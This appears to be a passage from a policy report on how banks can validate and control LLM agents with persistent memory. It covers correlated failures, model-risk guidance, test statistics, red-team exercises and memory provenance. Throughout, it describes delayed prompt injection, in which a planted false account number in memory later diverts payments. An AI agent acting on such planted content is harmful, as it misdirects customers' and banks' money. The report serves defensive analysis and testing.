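Errors in separate agents partly cancel out only if the agents fail independently. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of wrongly selling $500 of a company's shares on a given day. If their errors are independent, about 100 agents wrongly sell each day, for a total of about $50,000, and the number rarely exceeds 130. If they all share the same model and news feed and always fail together, none of them wrongly sells on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day they sell $5 million at once. The daily average is $50,000 in both cases, but the market has far more trouble absorbing $5 million of sales in one day.

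Agents don't have to fail in perfect unison for this to matter. If N agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the number that fail is

√( p(1 − p) × [N + N(N − 1)ρ] )

In the example, this is about 10 agents when ρ = 0 and about 315 when ρ is only 0.1. Adding more agents of the same kind barely reduces the risk per agent, because the error they share remains.

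Agents can share an error in several ways. Thousands may run on the same model, read the same false headline or use the same data service. A software update can also spread a fault, as Knight's attempted repair did from one server to eight. Many agents could also save the same false report to memory, although they might then act on it at different times. Their selling would then be spread out and less disruptive, unless a common date such as the end of the month triggered them all.

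In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in markets could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the Financial Stability Board. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned about the risks posed by the most advanced AI and, separately, that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly fall.

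Freshfields notes that the UK Treasury can designate a technology provider as critical if its failure could threaten financial stability, which brings the provider under financial regulators' oversight. This could help with an outage at a company whose model many banks use, but it would do less about a false headline, because the model would be working normally. Quick and colleagues suggest that firms and regulators may need monitoring tools designed for the speed of agents.

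Experiments support part of the argument. The three newer models that Wang and Saxena tested usually sold on the same unsourced report, and a false headline caused a sharp fall in their simulated market. But the models disagreed about some hoaxes, so a mixture of models might soften the effect. Real customers also give their agents different instructions and hold different shares, and other traders might buy when the price fell for no good reason.

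The amounts that customers' agents control may still be too small to move large markets. If all 150,000 Robinhood customers with agent accounts in September had each sold $500 of the same stock on the same morning, the total would have been $75 million. That is a small part of a day's trading in the largest US companies but could overwhelm trading in a little-known one. Most of those customers would not own the stock, and many don't let their agents trade on their own.

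No one has yet traced a documented market fall to LLM agents acting together on false information. The idea that they could cause a wider crisis is therefore conjecture, though plausible for small stocks. To test it, regulators would need to know which orders came from agents and which models and data feeds those agents used. A broker that sees only a customer's order can't supply all of this information.

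## Whether testing can vouch for an agent whose memory changes

A bank that has estimated the cost of a compromised decision still has to decide whether its agent is safe enough to use. Banks make this kind of decision about other software through model risk management. That process suits a model that scores loan applications, because the model stays as it was when tested until someone changes it, but an agent with persistent state can change whenever it reads an email.

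### How a bank vouches for a model

The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The bank lists the model in an inventory, with enough detail to judge its risks.
2. Before first use, reviewers validate the model. They examine its assumptions and data, and test it on loans it has not seen.
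3. Experts challenge it. They need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.
4. The bank compares predictions with outcomes. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 6% did, it needs adjusting.
5. The bank keeps monitoring the model in case its customers, products or markets change.

Models that affect more money, or serve a more important purpose, get more of this work. The table applies the five steps to an agent that pays suppliers or trades:

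| Step | What it would detect | What it would miss | Tried on agents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | An agent nobody approved, or one with access it doesn't need | What the agent has stored | US examiners have asked banks to map their uses of AI |
| Validation | Weakness to the attacks the reviewers try | Content that an outsider plants after the tests | Yes, by researchers and at least one insurer |
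| Expert challenge | A design that takes account numbers from the agent's own notes | Flaws the experts don't know about | No published results |
| Comparison with outcomes | Payments that suppliers say never arrived | Bad decisions with no clear right answer, such as a sale on false news | Only in simulations |
| Monitoring | A sudden change in payees or amounts | One wrong payment of the usual amount | Partly, through brokers' activity feeds |

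Comparing outcomes can be slow even when the bank has plenty of data. Take the earlier lending agent, which decides 200 applications a day and wrongly refuses 1% of them because of a false entry in its memory, and suppose that it normally approves 60%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change of size δ in an approval rate q, by the usual statistical standard, the bank needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q(1 − q) / δ²

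decisions. With q = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, that is about 18,800 decisions, or 94 working days. By then the agent would have wrongly refused nearly 190 people.

### Guidance that leaves agents out

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance on model risk management, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as more flexible, with a narrower definition of a model. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

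A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also tells banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance does not cover. A bank that lets an agent pay invoices must therefore still control the agent, but the guidance does not explain how to validate it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, supports removing a framework that did not fit agents but warns that failing to replace it is dangerous, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents.

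The three agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and does not appear to have been published by early December. The FDIC has issued a separate request that mentions agents, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns how the agency examines banks' technology, not how banks should validate models.

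Examiners have received guidance before banks. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". One of its six parts is assurance, meaning evidence that controls continue to work. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or suppliers can change its behaviour. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

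State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own playbook for examining AI in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Every US bank has either a national or a state charter, so examiners using a playbook could now question nearly all of them about agents.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, set out its expectations for managing model risk in SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. Unlike SR 26-2, SS1/23 does not exclude agents, and its definition of a model allows for outputs that are not numbers. The regulator also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for model risk. However, SS1/23 is aimed at banks with permission to calculate their capital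 requirements using their own models. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post that recommends it as a parallel, acknowledges that it is not a framework for agents. A UK bank therefore has a clearer reason than a US one to put an agent in its model inventory, but little more guidance on what to do about the agent's memory.

### A test covers one state of the agent

Let p(s) be the chance that an ordinary request leads to harm when the agent starts with persistent state s. A bank that tests an agent before launch estimates p(s(0)), where s(0) is the memory on the test date. After t interactions the memory is s(t), and p(s(t)) can be very different. In the supplier example, the agent is very unlikely to pay the attacker on day 2. Once it saves the false account number on day 3, it may send every payment meant for that supplier to the attacker.

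Repeating the validation on day 20 would not help if the reviewers again used a clean copy of the agent. They would need to copy its live memory and compare the account numbers in it with the verified supplier file. Once they know to make that comparison, they can do it without testing the agent.

Routine monitoring could miss the problem too. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* notes that a system can run normally technically while taking harmful actions. The OCC also suggests that examiners treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This would catch a payments agent that started deleting files, but it could miss a harmful payment to a regular supplier, because the bank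 approved the agent to pay that supplier's invoices.

A bank can avoid part of this problem by certifying a control that does not depend on the agent's memory. If the bank's payment software refuses every account number outside the verified file, the agent cannot pay an unlisted account, whatever it has stored. Reviewers can check the code and test that it rejects unlisted numbers. Emails the agent reads later cannot invalidate that result, but a change to the software or an unauthorised addition to the file could.

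Such a certificate covers the bank's software rather than the agent's judgement. It would show that money can go only to known suppliers, but not that the agent pays the right invoices. Similarly, a bank could certify the largest position a trading agent can take, but not that the agent has good reasons for a trade. To assess the agent's judgement, the bank has to test the agent itself.

### What 300 clean tests would prove

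Suppose a bank runs 300 independent tests of an attack and the agent passes them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 tests without a failure.

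A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an attack that criminals rarely try, but fraudsters can send many false invoices at little cost. If a fraudster sends one to each of 200 companies, and each company's agent has an independent 1% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one agent is fooled is about 87%.

The calculation also assumes independent tests. A bank could write 30 scenarios and run each of them ten times, but runs of the same scenario tend to give the same result. If groups of k runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent tests they are worth is about

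n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 5.3%. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, they would be equivalent to only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

A deeper problem is that the result applies only to the kinds of attack tested, however many tests are run. A criminal looks for an attack that works, and it may not be in the reviewer's sample. A bank could run thousands of tests with an older attack, measure the agent's failure rate precisely, and still know almost nothing about how the agent would handle a refined attack like Pulipaka and colleagues'.

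Tests of delayed attacks also take longer to run. If each test has one interaction to plant the attack, 20 ordinary interactions and one to trigger it, 300 tests take 6,600 interactions. The bank would have to repeat many of the tests when its supplier changed the model, because an attack that one version resists can work every time on the next.

Scoring mistakes can matter more than any of this. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) combined two sets of tests that recorded success in opposite ways, which initially reversed all the banking-task results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had resisted all 141 attacks, so the uncorrected scoring would have shown it failing every time. The researchers found the mistake before publication and checked the corrected labels by hand. A bank's reviewers could also check a sample of passes and failures by hand, especially when a result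 is close to 0% or 100%.

### Attacking the live system

Financial regulators already have a form of testing that covers more than the model. In threat-led penetration testing, specialists attack a firm's live systems as criminals or hostile states might, using intelligence about who is likely to target the firm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms selected by the authorities to do this at least every three years. TIBER-EU, a framework from the EU's central banks, sets out the method. The Bank of England runs a similar scheme called CBEST.

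In an EU test, intelligence specialists first describe plausible attackers and what they would want. Testers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to get it, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about the exercise. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders review the exercise together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

This format could suit delayed manipulation because any 12 weeks include at least two month-ends, when many companies pay their bills. The control team could choose a harmless false record, such as a supplier account number that really belongs to the bank, so that any misdirected money would stay there. The testers would try to plant it in the agent's memory in one session, then wait for staff unaware of the test to request a routine payment in another. The testers would note whether the agent stored the number, whether anything stopped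 the payment, and how long the defenders took to find the cause.

Such a test would cover the whole chain, including the supplier file, the person who approves payments and the staff who investigate complaints. It would miss attacks that the testers did not try, and it would soon be out of date. If the supplier updated the model every three months, the bank would go through about 12 versions between tests. The test could also leave false records behind, because agents sometimes copy stored records into new entries. The control team would need a way to find and remove every copy.

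No firm or regulator appears to have published a threat-led test of this kind on an agent. The closest example comes from the life insurer in the Financial Stability Board's final report. The insurer found that its agents could be manipulated, but the published account does not mention manipulation planted in one session and triggered in another.

Between large tests, banks could run small ones, much as many firms send their own staff fake phishing emails. If a bank planted 20 harmless false records over a year and its controls caught 18, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The bank would also learn how many days detection takes, which has a large effect on losses and can't be measured by testing the model alone.

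### Labelling what the agent remembers

The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), a group of large European banks and insurers, has made the most detailed proposals for memory. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (June 2026) recommends that firms treat an agent's memory as "a regulated decision input", which means controlling what goes into it as carefully as the data they feed into a credit model.

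The central idea is to divide the agent's memory into two parts. The agent could record its observations in the first part, but only information in the second could determine its decisions. In EFR's example, a fraud-detection agent can add only information from trusted, digitally signed sources to the second part. If it infers a new rule from something it has read, the rule stays in quarantine until someone validates it. Firms would also label every entry with its source, log every change and restrict who or what can write to memory.

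In the supplier example, the agent could still note on day 3 that an email gave new bank details, but it could not use them on day 31 unless somebody had confirmed them with the supplier. This restriction protects against a corrupted record even if nobody recognises the email as an attack, and it would also help contain a planted instruction.

EFR also suggests letting memories expire and resetting them periodically, but this is less reliable. The agent pays the false account 28 days after saving it, so a two-week expiry would prevent the payment but a two-month one would not. A short expiry would also erase correct details, which the agent would then have to look up again. That would be safe if it used the verified file, but if it searched the inbox, it could retrieve the attacker's email again.

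The proposals are sensible but untested as a package. Security specialists from banks and insurers developed them in workshops, and EFR presents no measurements of how well they work. EFR was still seeking feedback from its members, who do not have to adopt the proposals.

Hossain and Haldar's experiment gives some evidence on what provenance can do for an agent. They built a map of each run from its logs, linking every saved note to the later step that retrieved it and every identifier to the later step that used it. In one run, hostile text appeared 16 steps before the agent sent a sensitive email, but only five links separated them on the map. They then replayed recorded decisions through a simple gate that blocks a sensitive action if untrusted text is too close to it on the map.

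At the strictest setting, which blocked only actions within two links, the gate stopped five more of the 201 attacks than a gate that counted steps, without blocking any more of the 73 legitimate actions. This gain was not statistically significant. At eight links, it stopped 48 more attacks but also blocked 15 more legitimate actions, about a fifth of the total. Closeness alone is therefore a crude basis for blocking payments. A rule about the source, such as requiring account numbers to come from the verified file, is more precise.

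The same study of structural distance found the gap between long tasks (96.9%) and banking tasks (33.8%). Those figures come from different versions of the map; on the same version, they are 91.0% and 33.8%. More importantly, the percentages measure how often the map revealed a shorter route than the order of steps, not how often old text stayed close to a sensitive action. In the banking tasks, hostile text was typically only five steps from the action, which left little room for a shortcut. Those tasks also had no notes that the agent saved and retrieved later. The lower banking figure is therefore not good evidence that banking agents are less exposed to delayed manipulation.

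Even when provenance labels survive, they don't show whether the source has been compromised. A label would show that an account number came from a supplier's genuine email address, but not that a thief had taken over the address. Similarly, a trading agent could correctly label a false report as coming from the Associated Press's account, as with the hacked post of 2013.

### Replaying a decision and undoing a memory

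When a payment goes wrong, a bank needs to find out why. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals and system changes. EFR adds memory updates to this list. These matter most here because the email that started a delayed attack may not be among the inputs from the day of the payment.

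With complete records, investigators could replay the decision. They would restore the agent's memory, instructions and tool results as they were just before the payment, disconnect the real payment system, and make the same request 20 times. Then they would remove the suspect note and repeat the request another 20 times. If the agent tried to pay the false account in all of the first runs and none of the second, the note was almost certainly the cause. They need repeated runs because the same model can respond differently to identical inputs.

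Researchers routinely make this kind of comparison by running an agent with and without hostile text, but no bank appears to have published a replay of a real incident. Replay can be difficult in practice because the supplier may have withdrawn the model version that made the payment. A full record also contains a great deal of customer data, which the bank may have to delete after a time. Because replay starts only once someone suspects a decision, it is better at explaining losses than preventing them.

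US regulators have already asked banks whether they can track and audit agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Shutting an agent down stops further payments, but if it restarts with the same memory, it will still have the false account number.

The bank could instead roll the memory back to a copy from before the attack. In the supplier example, returning to day 2 would lose everything useful the agent had learned in about 140 interactions. Deleting only the false note would keep the rest, but the agent may have written other entries based on it. The bank could find and delete those too if it had good records of where each entry came from, but otherwise a full rollback is safer.

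Neither deletion nor full rollback of the agent's memory removes the original email from the inbox or gets the money back. Deletion had disappointing results in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and little evidence has been published on full rollback in a working financial agent. A bank could test rollback cheaply by planting a harmless record, letting the agent work for a month, restoring the earlier copy of its memory and checking whether the record comes back.

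### Changes, suppliers and incidents

Banks normally require someone to test and approve a change to important software before it goes live, a practice called change control. Knight Capital's missed server shows what can happen without it. For an agent, change control has to cover instructions, tools and permissions as well as code. Steptoe points out that giving an agent more authority can change its risk considerably even if the model stays the same.

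Change control would catch an employee who connected the agent to a new payment tool without approval, but it would miss a change that arrived through memory. A note such as "always use the most recent bank details" has much the same effect as a new line in the agent's instructions, but an email could add it to memory without anyone's approval. EFR's quarantine for new rules would close this gap by treating such notes as changes that need review. Change control is routine for software, but no one has published measurements of how well it protects agents with memory.

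Many banks get their agents from outside companies, which may use another company's model. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's advice that contracts should require notice of important changes and incidents, because a supplier can switch to models newer than the agreement. With this notice, a bank can know when its old test results no longer apply. But an agent's memory can contain a false entry even if nobody has updated the agent, so the bank also needs the right to inspect and export that memory.

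US agencies are proposing to relax their 2023 guidance on suppliers, which they say banks have applied too broadly, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The new version would let banks match their checks to the risk of each supplier and accept some remaining risk. Staff could then spend less time on low-risk suppliers, such as lift maintenance firms, and more on the company that stores a payment agent's memory. But the agencies would not penalise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, so a careless bank would have little reason to examine that company.

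Incident reporting could reveal a pattern that no single bank can see. One misdirected payment looks like ordinary fraud, but five banks reporting the same account number in their agents' memories would point to a campaign. The FCA's decision to extend its reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses is a start, though it is too recent to have produced results on delayed manipulation. Attacks that nobody notices will still go unreported. Reports will be most useful to banks that have labelled their agents' memories, because those banks can search for the account number or the sender before the next payment is due.
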